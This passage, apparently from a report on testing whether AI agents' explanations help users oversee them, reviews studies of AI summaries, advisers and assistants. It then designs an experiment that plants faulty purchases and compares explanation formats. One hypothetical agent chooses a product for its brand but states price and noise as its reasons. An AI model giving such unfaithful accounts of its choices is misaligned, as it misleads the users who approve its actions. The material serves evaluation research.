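An explanation can also change what the user thinks of a product before they check the decision. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *First Impressions* using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews, which they edited to be clearly positive or clearly negative. Their 278 participants rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags on five-point scales. They gave a first rating from the product description, a second after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third after seeing the other.

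An AI summary shifted people's attitude to a product toward the summary's assessment by about 0.9 points when it came before the customer reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar effect whether they came first or second. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. When a summary conflicted with the reviews, the reviews had more influence.

Participants didn't fully notice the effect of the summaries. In about 28% of all cases, the AI summary influenced people's intention to buy the product more than the reviews did, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5%. A warning not to trust the AI may therefore fail, because many of these people already thought they were discounting it.

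The experiment measured how much the summaries influenced people, not whether people caught errors, since neither version of a summary was the right verdict on the product. Still, it suggests an easy change to the approval screen. The agent could show the listings for A and B before its recommendation, so that the user first forms an impression from the facts. Wang and colleagues asked people to imagine buying for a friend, and nobody spent any money, so a supplier should test the change with its own customers.

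*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* also measures whether people made suitable choices. Each participant read a description of an imaginary investor, such as someone who wanted steady income. A small Llama model interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed shares in four companies. The participant then ranked the shares, and the researchers calculated the correlation between this ranking and an expert's, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones.

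The average correlation was 0.11 with an adviser that ignored the interview. With an adviser that used it, the correlation was 0.48 when the adviser had correctly identified most of the participant's preferences and −0.23 when it had not. Participants barely noticed whether the adviser was using their preferences. They rated both versions 5.69 out of 7 for knowledge of the shares and almost equally for understanding their needs.

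The adviser may not be the only cause of the negative correlation. Some participants confused basic terms such as growth and value stocks, which could have distorted both their interviews and their rankings. Either way, an agent that has misread "quiet" will give explanations that fit its misreading, and a user who doesn't know the subject will have trouble noticing. The user would have a better chance of catching the mistake if the agent showed the preferences it was using than if it explained each choice.

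People can follow advice without relying on it too much. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, 81% of participants revised their portfolios after seeing the AI's recommendation. Of those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half the suggested change. But the risky and cautious recommendations led to portfolios with no detectable difference in expected return for the risk taken. No recommendation was plainly wrong for a given person, so the experiment can't show whether people followed the advice too much or too little.

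Ratings of an adviser also cannot replace measurements of behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but final donations did not differ among people advised by AI, people advised by humans, and people who received no advice.

### A complete test for a personal agent

To test whether its explanations protect users, a supplier has to plant faults and count how many the users catch. Each fault needs a matching case in which the same decision is sound. For example, one participant's instructions could be that any machine under 55 decibels will do. Buying B is then a fault, because A is quiet enough and costs $80 less. Another participant's instructions could be to buy the quietest machine within the budget, which makes B the right choice. The order, the record and the agent's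 explanation would be identical in both cases, so participants could judge both correctly only by comparing the purchase with what they wanted.

Other faults should test different parts of the explanation. The agent could order a machine that is too wide for the kitchen, miss a better machine on a page it never opened, or move a gym session that the user had marked as fixed. A reason that compares machine A with machine B might reveal a trade-off between price and noise that the user doesn't want, but only the record could reveal that the agent never opened the page with the better machine.

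Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four versions:

| Version | What the user sees in addition to the order |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Record only | The searches, the pages opened and the prices found |
| Stated reason | "I chose B because it is 6 decibels quieter than A for $80 more." |
| Empty reason | "I chose B because it was the best match for everything you asked me to find." |

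The empty reason tests whether people respond to the mere presence of a reason. If users catch as many faults with the empty reason as with the stated one, the information in the stated reason isn't helping. The two should be about the same length, since longer explanations make people more confident. Comparing how many faults users catch with the stated reason and with the record would show whether the agent's own account is more useful than the facts the software can supply.

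The supplier should then report five scores and not combine them:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the stated reason predicts what the agent does when the supplier changes the price, the noise level or the order of the listings and reruns the choice.
- **Understanding:** whether users can predict the agent's next purchase.
- **Faults caught:** the share of bad decisions that users reject or correct.
- **Sound decisions kept:** the share of good decisions that they accept.
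- **Time:** how long users spend, including any time on setting rules.

An explanation can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If an agent chose B for its brand but gave the $80 and the 6 decibels as its reasons, the explanation would score badly on faithfulness, yet the $80 might be enough for a thrifty user to reject the order. Users might also read a perfectly faithful explanation and still accept a bad purchase.

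The test needs more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in faults caught from 40% to 30%, the supplier would need about 360 planted faults in each version. If each participant saw four faults among 20 decisions, that would take 90 people per version, or 360 people across the four versions. The test would actually need more people than that, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

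A single session would still overstate how carefully people check, because participants know that someone is testing them and one decision in five is bad. The supplier should follow some of them for several weeks while they use the agent for their own shopping. It could plant a fault in about one order in 50 and cancel that order before any payment. Participants would have to agree to this beforehand, which might make them a little more watchful. Comparing the first week with the sixth would show whether they kept reading the explanations or had started approving orders automatically. Faults that would affect friends, such as a message with private details, should be tested only in the simulation.

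### What researchers have already tested

In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation for explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure and no people. Human-grounded evaluation uses people and a simplified task. Application-grounded evaluation, the most expensive and most relevant, has people do the real task with the real system.

The faithfulness score belongs to the first level, and work on it is well advanced. For example, Mayne and colleagues' simulatability test needed no human readers. The experiment in which people predicted how an AI would label wavy lines belongs to the second level. Several studies of reliance fall between the second and third levels because people judged realistic work but had little or nothing of their own at stake.

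| Study | Participants | Bad and sound decisions | Explanations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 248 people recruited online | Three flawed and three correct plans | None |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | Equal numbers of wrong and correct answers | Two displays of the record |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | Hidden faults, visible faults and correct work | None |
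| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | Seven oversteps and 11 required actions | None |
| Choi and colleagues | 400 employees with pensions | No planted faults | A short reason or none |

Yan's experiment comes closest to the complete test, because lay people supervised a personal assistant and the results list oversteps and required actions separately. However, it did not vary the explanations. The pension experiment did, but it contained no faults for people to catch. None of the five studies included an empty reason, scored how faithful the explanations were, or followed people for weeks.

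A supplier could fill the largest gap by repeating Yan's simulated day with the four versions of the explanation. With seven oversteps per person, about 50 people per version would provide the 360 faults. Recruiting 100 per version would allow for the similarity between one person's decisions. Yan paid participants $10 each for a session of about 11 minutes, so paying 400 participants would cost about $4,000.
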